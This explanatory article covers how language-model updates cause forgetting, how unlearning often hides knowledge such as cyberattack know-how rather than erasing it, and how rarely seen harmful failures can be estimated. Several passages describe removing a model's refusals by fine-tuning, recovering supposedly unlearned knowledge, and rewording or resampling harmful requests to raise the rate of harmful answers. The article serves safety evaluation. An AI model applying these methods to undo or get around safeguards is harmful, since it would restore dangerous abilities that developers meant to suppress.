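The problem affects even very narrow updates. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) changes single facts in a model and checks up to 30 facts at each of five distances from the changed one, such as facts about a related person or place. It can count a fact as lost only if the model answered it correctly before the change. It also asks 50 unrelated questions, which can reveal a general collapse but are the only check on everything else the model knows.

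### Forecasting what a model will forget

Testers could focus on the items most at risk if they could forecast the losses. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) tried to predict which earlier answers a model would lose when they corrected a single mistake.

The lost answers can seem unrelated to the correction. After the language model FLAN-T5 learned the right answer to a question about public relations, it wrongly classified "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as not duplicates.

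The model's internal scores for its first word explain the error. On the weight-loss questions, "duplicates" originally scored −2.23, slightly higher than "not" at −2.30. The correction greatly lowered the scores of both words on the public-relations question, where neither was a plausible answer. About a tenth of that change carried over to the weight-loss questions, where "not" now scored higher, at −2.56 compared with −2.63 for "duplicates".

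Jin and Ren trained a second model to make such forecasts. They measured its accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted losses that occur with the share of actual losses that are predicted, and has a maximum of 100. The second model scored between 43 and 79, depending on the language model and the method of updating it. When the update changed all the weights, the second model scored 67 for one language model and 52 for another. A rule that ignored the correction and always named the most frequently forgotten items scored 56 and 48, respectively. Much of the second model's success therefore came from identifying items that are easily forgotten.

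The forecasts were still useful for choosing what to replay. After a series of corrections, one model had lost 9.3% of its accuracy on old items. Replaying random old items reduced the loss to 5.8%, and replaying the ones forecast to be forgotten reduced it to 1.6%. But the forecasts' F1 score fell from 75 to 50 on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, and they predicted a smaller share of the losses as corrections accumulated.

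In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024), Jin and Ren used a method from film recommendation to predict what a model forgets after an update. A streaming service can guess a viewer's taste from a few ratings by finding other viewers who gave similar ones. Jin and Ren measured what a model forgot after each of many updates, checked 30 items after a new update, and predicted the rest from earlier updates with similar losses. The F1 score was 58 on familiar kinds of tasks and about 44 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. Forgetting followed more complicated patterns in newer and more capable models, which makes it harder to predict.

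Similarity between the old and new material barely predicted forgetting. Even the overlap between their gradients, which determines interference for very small training steps, had a correlation of only 0.06 with forgetting.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, help explain why losses after an update go unnoticed. They measured how small changes to the weights affected 64 chosen facts at a time. From these measurements they could accurately predict the effects of other small changes, with correlations of at least 0.97, but five predictions of forgetting failed. In one model, forgetting a fact took a change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check their method.

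They then calculated an upper limit on each fact's chance of being forgotten, and certified a fact as safe if the limit was below 5%. Their most careful formula certified 23.8% of the facts that had survived a trial run. The model forgot none of these in 34,256 checks. A simplified formula certified 81%, but its limits proved too low in 14 of 112 experimental conditions. The measurements typically took as much computation as 38 of the short training runs the researchers studied. Most of the facts without a certificate also survived.

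Other possible warning signs have mixed records:

- *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 biological terms whose database codes a model knew. Fine-tuning made it lose 24 of them, and neither the popularity of a term nor signs of deeper knowledge predicted which, though 43 terms are too few to rule out a moderate effect.
- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues found so informative. A larger divergence came with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each comparison included only six training runs.
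- Sheng and Lu found that the new version's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while differences between the two versions' probabilities helped more often with harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every update.

Forecasts can therefore improve on random checking, but they only rank or certify items that someone has already listed. Jin and Ren needed examples from the model's own training data, and Su and Zhang had to choose their facts in advance.

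### When a test result expires

A test result is evidence about the version tested. After an update changes the weights, the old score may still be a reasonable estimate of the new average, but it no longer shows that the model gives any particular answer. In Harmon and colleagues' four-option example, the model could answer about 73% of the items without guessing before the update, so a corrected loss of 8% of all items means it lost roughly one in nine of those answers.

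*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that an audit result gives no sign that it has expired. The paper distinguishes two kinds of change that can happen under the same product name. In version drift, the provider delivers the same model in a different way. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

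Customers have noticed such changes even when a model's name stayed the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to evaluate other AI agents and measured how it influenced their preferences. The effect was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 but zero in all eight runs in June, although the procedure and the dated model name had not changed. The paper concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation, and that its result stayed valid for only weeks.

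That conclusion is too strong, because behaviour can change while the weights stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to change under a given name. At a low effort setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs but none of the later ones. One component of the bias under study halved while another stayed exactly the same, so a single summary figure could have missed the change. The paper recommends recording the date of every test as well as the model's name.

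### What old checkpoints make possible

If the developer has kept the old checkpoint, testers can put a new question to both versions, even years after the update. They still lack the missing inventory, but they no longer have to think of every question in advance. They can also tell whether a newly discovered error is a loss or an old gap, and researchers can compare the internals of the two versions.

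Two checkpoints also make it possible to look for changes without knowing the right answers. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple drift statistic:

D = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

An outcome is a type of response, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. The paper recommends running each update on a permanent set of requests and a fresh one, then inspecting the requests where the old and new versions produce different outcomes. Some of these differences will be improvements. The statistic also doesn't capture a change from a right answer to a wrong one, because both count as answering, so testers have to check the content of the answers separately.

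A developer can also keep using the old model for some requests. Sheng and Lu tried this for the questions whose answers were most likely to have flipped. Their method is only a proof of concept and depends on the same imperfect warning signs. Combining the two models' weights is less promising. When Harmon and colleagues averaged old and new checkpoints, the results were unreliable, and one merged model often repeated words without reaching an answer.

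Storage is a small obstacle for developers who want to keep old versions of a model, since a checkpoint with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Customers who use a model over the internet lose access to the old version when the provider withdraws it. After that, they can compare the new version only with answers they saved from the old one.

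## Whether forgotten knowledge is erased or only hidden

A sample-wise comparison counts every newly wrong answer as forgotten, but the update may have left the right answer in the weights and only changed how the model responds to the question. Similarly, someone who can't recall an actor's name may remember it at once on hearing the first letter. Developers need to know which has happened because a small repair may be enough to recover hidden knowledge, and a model that no longer answers dangerous questions may still contain the answers.

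### Answers that come back

An easy way to check is to change the prompt. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan showed in 2024 that a different prompt can restore abilities a language model seemed to have lost, as Palit, Draye and colleagues note in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (2026). Both prompts run on the same weights, so the ability must still have been there, unless the new prompt reveals the answer.

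Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tried brief retraining instead. They used a version of Llama 2 that refused every harmful request in their test. Fine-tuning on ten examples reduced its refusal rate to 0%, and fine-tuning on ten refusals written by the original model raised it back to about 99%. They call this spurious forgetting, by which they mean that the model keeps the knowledge and loses only the ability to apply it to the task. However, refusing is a single habit, and ten examples might be enough to teach it to a model that never had it.

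Their experiment with facts is harder to dismiss. They invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and a university. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 of these people, then on questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new ones. Its accuracy on the earlier questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of this final training, and later rose to about 20%.

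At many points during the new training, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of the test questions after 150 steps of the new training, and 96% at the end. One invented person's birthday reveals nothing about another's, so the retraining could not have taught the model the answers it was tested on. The new training had therefore erased at most about 4% of them. The conclusion is stronger because the 96% counted only answers that matched in full, while the 10% required only the first token to match.

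The recovery used half of the old questions, which is a lot of data, so it doesn't show that ten examples would have restored the facts. Zheng and colleagues also found that the first 150 steps of training on the new task changed the weights along much the same axes as the earlier question practice, which suggests that those steps mostly undid that practice. They then tried to prevent the loss without using old data. Freezing the lowest layers raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while other methods reached 22% at best.

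When a Llama 3 model learned eight real tasks in sequence, its accuracy on an old task sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded while it was learning a different one.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues reproduced such a rebound in October 2026 in a setup that let them trace its cause. They also used invented biographies, but randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. The 2,000 people in set A have answers from one half and the 2,000 in set B have answers from the other, so if Boston is in A's half, nobody in B comes from Boston. They trained an eight-layer transformer on both sets together until it recalled every fact, then trained it only on 500 new people.

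When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B was mostly intact, but A went through three phases:

- **Collapse:** recall of A fell to 12% within about 50 steps, when the model had learned fewer than half of the new facts.
- **Recovery:** recall of A partly returned as the model learned the rest of the new facts.
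- **Erosion:** recall of A then declined slowly, to 29% after 1,200 steps.

This transformer had only attention parts. In a version that also had MLP blocks, recall of A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then fell again to 75%. The new training included no facts from A, so the recovery can only have come from knowledge that survived the first drop.

The model's scores at the lowest point support this. It recalled only 12% of A's facts, but the right answer still outscored every other answer in A's half for 86% of them. Each half has about 64 to 110 possible answers, so chance alone would rank the right answer first for less than 2% of facts.

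A developer who stopped training at the lowest point would therefore see far more forgetting than one who continued a little longer. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved that point from step 34 to as late as step 100, but it always came when the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. Higher learning rates also made the collapse deeper, so some of the forgetting that badly chosen settings cause may be reversible.

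### A shift that all old facts share

To find the mechanism, Palit and colleagues reduced the network to an associative memory, which retrieves a fact's answer from its key. Each key combines a part that all facts share with a part of its own:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is the shared part, eᵢ is the part specific to fact i, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. The keys for biographies have a shared part because questions about hometowns differ mainly in the name. A first table of weights, W₁, turns the key into a list of activations h. A normalisation step then rescales h to a fixed length, as in every transformer layer, and a second table, W₂, turns the result into a score for each possible answer.

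As in the single neuron, the interference depends on the new error and the overlap between inputs. The specific parts of different keys are nearly at right angles, so every new key overlaps with every old one by about α. Fine-tuning therefore moves the activations of each old fact at a rate of roughly:

dh/dt ≈ −α × (average error of the new facts)

The error is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to a new fact's activations. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all move together in what is called the common shift. The errors add up if all the new answers lie in one half, since they all push towards that half, but mostly cancel out if the answers come from both halves. In the model, using answers from both halves made the shift's push towards the new half about ten times weaker.

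Suppose the model scores Boston 5, Denver 3 and Leeds 2 for a person from Boston, and only Leeds is in the half with the new answers. A shift that adds 4 to the score of every answer in that half raises Leeds to 6, so the model outputs "Leeds". Boston still scores higher than Denver, and subtracting 4 from the scores in that half for every person restores the right answer.

If training also lowered Boston's score to 2.5 for this person alone, Denver would overtake it, and no correction that is the same for everyone could repair the error. Such fact-specific drift builds up slowly from small accidental overlaps between the specific parts of the keys, and it causes the erosion. When the simplified model got a fact from A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact.

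### Why the shift shrinks again

The normalisation step explains the recovery. It keeps the total length of the activations fixed, so a larger shared component leaves less room for what is specific to each fact. If the specific part has size 1 and the shift has size 3, the specific part makes up only 1/√10, or 32%, of the total length after rescaling. The size of the shift, s, changes at the rate:

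ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_shared − sγ_individual) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of activations and σ is the size of the specific part of each new fact. The two γ terms measure how strongly the shared direction and the specific parts favour the right answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions. Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the terms inside determine whether the shift grows or shrinks.

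Suppose σ = 1 and γ_shared = 0.1. Early in training, the specific parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, so γ_individual might be −2. The brackets then contain 0.1 + 2s, and the shift grows, which initially helps the model by masking the wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, γ_individual might be +2. The brackets then contain 0.1 − 2s, and the shift shrinks whenever it is above 0.05, because it now masks right answers. Undoing the shift for the new facts also undoes it for the old ones.

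A fuller version of the equation, which tracks each new fact separately, predicted the measured shift to within 1% of its range. Without normalisation, the rate is just αγ_shared, and nothing pulls the shift back. When Palit and colleagues removed the normalisation step, recall of the old facts collapsed and never recovered. Even with normalisation, the recovery is incomplete, partly because the pull fades as the errors on the new facts disappear.

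### Taking the shift out

If these explanations are right, removing the shift should bring the old facts back. In the associative memory, Palit and colleagues removed the part of the update to W₁ that acts on the shared part of the keys. This raised recall of A from 17% to 100% at its lowest point, and from 55% to 91% after about 1,000 steps. By then most of the missing facts were still hidden, but drift had made about 9% of the facts in A unrecoverable by this edit.

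Blocking the shift throughout training prevented the collapse but did not improve final recall. After 5,000 steps, the model recalled 45% of A, compared with 51% when nothing was blocked. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the facts that were not replayed from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. Replay can therefore protect facts that the developer did not think to include, but mainly against the temporary loss.

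For each attribute, the researchers averaged the change in the transformer's scores across A's facts and subtracted that average from every fact's scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The result is strong evidence that the facts had survived, because a correction that is the same for everyone cannot supply any particular person's birthplace.

The last experiment used OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model with about a billion weights. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 real facts, of which the model recalled 87%. In separate runs, they trained it on invented people with randomly chosen attributes and on real products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token as a tracked old answer.

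A pretrained model receives questions in many forms, so there was no single average to subtract, and they worked on the weights instead. Any table of weight changes is a sum of simple tables, each the product of one column and one row, like the terms in the associative memory. They removed the largest of these, called the top singular component, from the update to each of 112 weight tables. This component made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical update.

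| New material | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts after removal | New facts recalled | New facts after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size left recall of the old facts unchanged. Recovered recall alone doesn't show that the knowledge was only hidden, however, because subtracting part of an update moves the weights back towards their old values, and subtracting all of it would restore even knowledge that the update had erased. Palit and colleagues therefore compared the edited model with the ordinary one at the point in training when both recalled the same number of new facts. With 34% of the product facts learned, the edited model recalled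 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one 73%. This suggests that the edit does more than undo part of the training, although it is less clear evidence than the result of subtracting a common average.

With the invented people, recall of the old facts also partly recovered by itself, from 28% to 38%. With the real products, it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shared direction stayed useful because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so training never removed the shift. Yet removing the top component restored 24 of the 32 percentage points lost by step 400. Most of the lost knowledge can therefore be hidden rather than erased, even when the loss persists through further training. The study used only one pretrained model, and the products differed from the invented people in other ways too, so the explanation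 for why the loss persisted is less certain than the finding that removing the component restored answers.

### When developers want a model to forget

Developers sometimes want a model to lose knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. In machine unlearning, they try to remove it by changing the weights of the trained model, without repeating its pre-training. If knowledge tends to survive even training designed to remove it, ordinary updates are likely to leave much of it in place too.

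Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, which is zero only if the weights contain no information about the answer. The definition applies to answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

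Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a test much like that of Zheng and colleagues. They applied unlearning to a set of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century. They then retrained the model on some of these facts and tested it on the others. Their recovery rate is:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

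For facts learned in pre-training, the rate was at least 88% with every method tested, provided the unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact. Lucky guesses inflate this figure somewhat. If the original model scored 60% on a four-option test, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores leaves 28 points out of 35, or roughly 80%, so most of the knowledge had survived.

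The unlearning methods looked better on facts Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. They conclude that tests on such facts may overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pre-training.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that simple changes to the prompt could increase accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the earlier performance. Such data cannot teach the missing answers, so this is good evidence that the answers were still in the weights.

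### What unlearning does inside the model

In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had been trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre ciberataques tras intentar borrarlo* (2026) reports that the scores of 23 models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions had fallen towards the level of guessing, while their general performance held up. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the possible answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right one first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

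Infobae reports two ways this happens. The methods with the best scores on the standard test work like a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular kind of input. Some neurons become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stay weakly active on other text, and their activity adds noise that disrupts the answer. With several other methods, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end, and the damage extends to unrelated text. In some of the models, undoing the changes to a small group of neurons restored lost answers, while undoing changes to randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

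The nine models outside the count of 14 may still have the knowledge, hidden in a way that this measure misses. The study also did not test whether any of the models could help somebody carry out an attack, which takes more than recognising a correct answer.

Methods that hide knowledge may even score better on the standard test than methods that remove it. Infobae reports that the researchers think real removal might score badly on current tests, because dangerous knowledge is connected with other subjects the model is supposed to retain. Facts are also usually spread across many neurons, as Shone and Dunlap found. Noise that appears only on cybersecurity text avoids both difficulties but leaves the knowledge in place.

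### Methods that may remove knowledge

The surest way to keep a fact out of the weights is never to train on it or on anything that would let a model infer it. This is hard when the training data includes billions of documents. A chemistry textbook, for example, is useful but may contain information that somebody could misuse.

Another approach, also recommended by the researchers in Infobae's report, is to separate dangerous knowledge during training. *Selective gradient masking*, a summary of work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a method that controls which weights learn from the dangerous material, so that developers can remove those weights later. Restoring the removed abilities took seven times more retraining than with traditional unlearning. The summary also reports that the method removed dangerous knowledge while preserving general abilities better than filtering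 the data did, especially when the data was imperfectly labelled.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to edit a trained model's stored knowledge more directly than by training it to give different answers. The method separates the weights into components, identifies and edits those that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, and recombines them. Whether this removes the knowledge depends on how completely the method finds those components, since the same fact can depend on different weights in different tasks.

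The sevenfold increase in retraining is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that relearning speed is hard to interpret without a baseline, and that some methods are designed to make a model slower to retrain. A model could therefore take a long time to relearn something it still stores.

### What an experiment can establish

A successful recovery is much more informative than a failed one. If a model gives an answer that the recovery procedure could not have supplied, the answer was still in the weights, whereas a failure may only mean that the procedure was the wrong one. Deeb and Roger give the example of linear probes, which are simple programs trained to read information from a model's activations. Probes did poorly on models that had undergone one kind of unlearning, although other researchers could still get the information out with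 suitable prompts.

Recovery experiments therefore set a lower limit on how much knowledge is hidden. After OLMo had trained on invented people for 400 steps, its recall of old facts had fallen by 49 percentage points. Removing one component from each update restored 32 of those points. Some of the knowledge behind the other 17 may be erased, but another procedure might restore more. A lower limit is enough for a developer who wants to repair an update, because they need only one procedure that works. But a developer who promises that a model has lost dangerous knowledge would have to rule out every possible recovery procedure, including ones nobody has invented yet.

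Researchers can also make the opposite error, mistaking knowledge supplied by the experiment for knowledge hidden in the model. This would happen if they retrained the model on the test questions or used a prompt that narrowed down the possible answers. Using invented or unrelated facts avoids the problem, and researchers can confirm this with a control model that never learned the facts. If the same retraining or prompt also raises the control's score, the increase is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

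The control also provides a baseline for relearning speed. If the updated model relearns the facts much faster than an otherwise similar model that never saw them, something useful has survived. If both need the same amount of training, and prompts, comparisons of answer scores and retraining on related material all fail to recover the facts, the case for erasure is strong. Training such a control is practical for a small research model, but for a leading commercial model it could mean repeating all of pre-training.

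The 1948-or-1949 example suggests an even more direct experiment. Researchers could train two sets of small models that differ only in which year they learn, apply the same unlearning procedure to all of them, and try to tell the sets apart from their weights. If they succeed more often than chance, the procedure has left information behind. If they don't, the answer may be gone, or the trace may be too faint for their method to detect.

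## How much a finite set of questions can show

Comparing checkpoints and trying to recover lost answers both involve questioning a model, and nobody can ask every question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of just 20 tokens. A billion computers, each testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but if only one in 10⁷⁰ made sense, there would still be 10³⁰ sensible prompts. Real prompts can also be thousands of tokens long.

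Testers use samples of questions, which work well for common failures. If an update makes a model lose 8% of its answers, a test of 1,000 random questions will usually estimate the loss at between about 6% and 10%. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of possible questions. Rare failures are much harder to measure, because a sample of ordinary size may not contain any.

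### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a model fails on a random question. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how high p could be after a clean result, testers look for the value at which such a result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

The failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table shows what it allows:

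| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

These are upper limits, and the model may never fail. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only a risk of death above about 3%.

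Safety tests of language models often find no failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.1%. They object that "zero is not a rate". In their own work, they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to compare passwords without leaking information. The original and fine-tuned models typically made no mistakes in 2,000 runs each, so the test could not show whether fine-tuning had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it had.

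Measuring a failure rate takes many more tests than showing that it is below a given limit. About 300,000 tests without a failure are enough to show that a rate is below one in 100,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of that size with a standard error of 10% of the rate takes 10 million tests.

The rule of three ignores everything the tester knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an estimate should include this knowledge, especially when no failure has occurred. Methods meant to assume nothing can also give different estimates. After n clean tests, treating all failure rates as equally likely initially gives an expected rate of about 1/n, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. A developer whose earlier models rarely failed could reasonably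 expect the same of the next one. But this assumes the update did not introduce the failure, which may be what the test is meant to find out.

### A million years of testing

Engineers met the same limit in safety-critical software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so observing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

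Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid so much testing. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

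Even a long test may not reveal that engineers have underestimated the rate of joint failures. Suppose engineers assume that these failures happen once in 10 billion hours, when the true rate is once in 10 million. The engineers could test for 100 years and would probably see no joint failures.

Few uses of a chatbot require a failure rate of one in a billion, and developers can run many tests in parallel. However, testing is more practical for systems that receive few inputs in use and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test ten a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. But users of a popular chatbot send far more prompts than its developer can test.

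### Sampling for lost facts

Suppose a developer had a complete list of a million facts that a model knew, although no such list exists. An update makes the model lose 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. The chance that 1,000 random questions miss every loss is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The developer would therefore see no losses 37% of the time. With 3,000 questions, that chance falls to 5%, but the developer would find only about three of the lost facts.

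A larger sample gives a better estimate of how many facts the model has lost. If 10,000 questions reveal ten losses, the total is probably between about 480 and 1,840. But the developer can name only ten of the lost facts, and finding half of all the losses by random sampling would take half a million questions. A sample can therefore help a developer decide whether to release an update, but it is little use to a customer who needs to know whether the model still has a particular fact.

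### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same distribution as real use, and that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Tests are not independent if they repeat the same few questions. Suppose 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions, each worded in 100 ways. If all the wordings of a question succeed or fail together, the developer has only 100 independent tests, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%.

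The wording of a request can greatly affect how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of less than one in a million of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". The second wording was the riskiest of the 25 versions, and a test with only the original wording would not have revealed that risk.

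A single answer to each question can also mislead, because a chatbot's answers are partly random. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely answer, without random choices, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests.

The way people use a model can also change after the test. Suppose a model always fails on a kind of prompt that makes up one in 100,000 of the questions from which a test is drawn. A test of 10,000 questions has about a 10% chance of including one. If a new product raises the share of such prompts to 1% of all use, the model will fail on at least 1% of queries, more than 30 times the upper limit implied by a test with no failures. The developer could test again on recent queries, but that test would not reflect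 later changes in use.

Even if every reply had at most a 0.03% chance of failing, a conversation with 100 replies could have a 3% chance of containing a failure. The 0.03% limit may not apply to long conversations, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt, and later prompts can look very different from the single questions in a test. To test these later prompts, testers need real conversations or a convincing simulation of a user.

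Finally, some test questions may have been in the training data, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 300 of 1,000 test questions and can answer 70% of such questions without memorisation. It scores 79%, which overstates its ability on new questions. If an update then erases the memorised answers, the score falls to about 70%, and the developer may think the model has lost some of its ability.

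Changing the names and numbers in a question is a partial remedy for contamination. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which leading models did worse on variants of school mathematics problems than on the originals. Contamination would produce this drop, but some of the new numbers may also have made the problems harder.

### Knowledge that combines facts

Sampling also requires a defined set of questions to draw from. Testers could in principle list facts such as birthdays or capital cities, but people also use a model to compare facts, draw conclusions from them and apply them to new problems. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs and more than 10¹⁷ groups of three. Most of these combinations are pointless, but a single useful pair can lead to many questions. Given two people's birth dates, for example, a tester can ask who was older, whether they could have met, or who was alive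 during a certain war.

No natural rule determines which of these questions belong on the list or how much each should count. Two testers could therefore sample at random from their own lists and get different failure rates for the same model. Questions from real users would provide a distribution, but only of what people have asked so far.

Testing facts and skills separately isn't enough either, because a model can have all the parts of an answer and still combine them wrongly. Kim and colleagues found an example with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that they ran at low reasoning effort. One problem involved 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and asked how many golf balls were blue if 2/7 of them were. The model correctly counted 84 golf balls, but then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The fraction 2/7 appeared in about 82% of its failures on variants of this problem. A test of fractions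 in general could easily have missed this weakness.

### Concentrating the tests

Such clusters of failures also reduce the number of questions a test needs. If testers know where a model tends to fail, they can ask more questions there and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose problems with the fraction 2/7 make up 5% of the questions of interest but half of the test. Each failure on them then counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimated failure rate stays correct on average, and the tester has many more failures to base it on.

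Kim and colleagues started with random variants of a problem and repeatedly shifted the sample towards those that models got wrong. In the best case, this method reduced the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 156. It also revealed differences between models that scored above 99.9%. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b had an estimated failure rate of 0.025%, compared with 0.061% for a Qwen mathematics model.

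The method needs a well-defined set of questions with known answers and some failures to learn from. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare to measure. A factor of 156 is therefore a large gain for failures testers can already find, but it doesn't show that the method would discover a failure that never appears in the initial samples.

### Forecasting from near misses

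Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use information that a simple count of failures discards. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a 0.1% or a 0.0001% chance of complying. They call this chance p the elicitation probability of the request, and convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Researchers then rank the test requests by score. Among the riskiest requests, each tenfold increase in rarity often adds roughly the same amount to the score. They can therefore fit a line to the ten highest scores to forecast the highest score in a much larger set.

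Suppose one request in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.7. These scores correspond to chances of a harmful answer of about 0.06% and 0.4%. Each tenfold step adds 0.3, so extending the line gives a score of −1.1 for one request in 100,000, or a 5% chance of a harmful answer. The developer can make this forecast without having seen a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. These results mostly concern the chance of getting one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller experiment that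 also counted other harmful answers, the method was right 75% of the time in predicting when the worst request would have more than a 50% chance of success.

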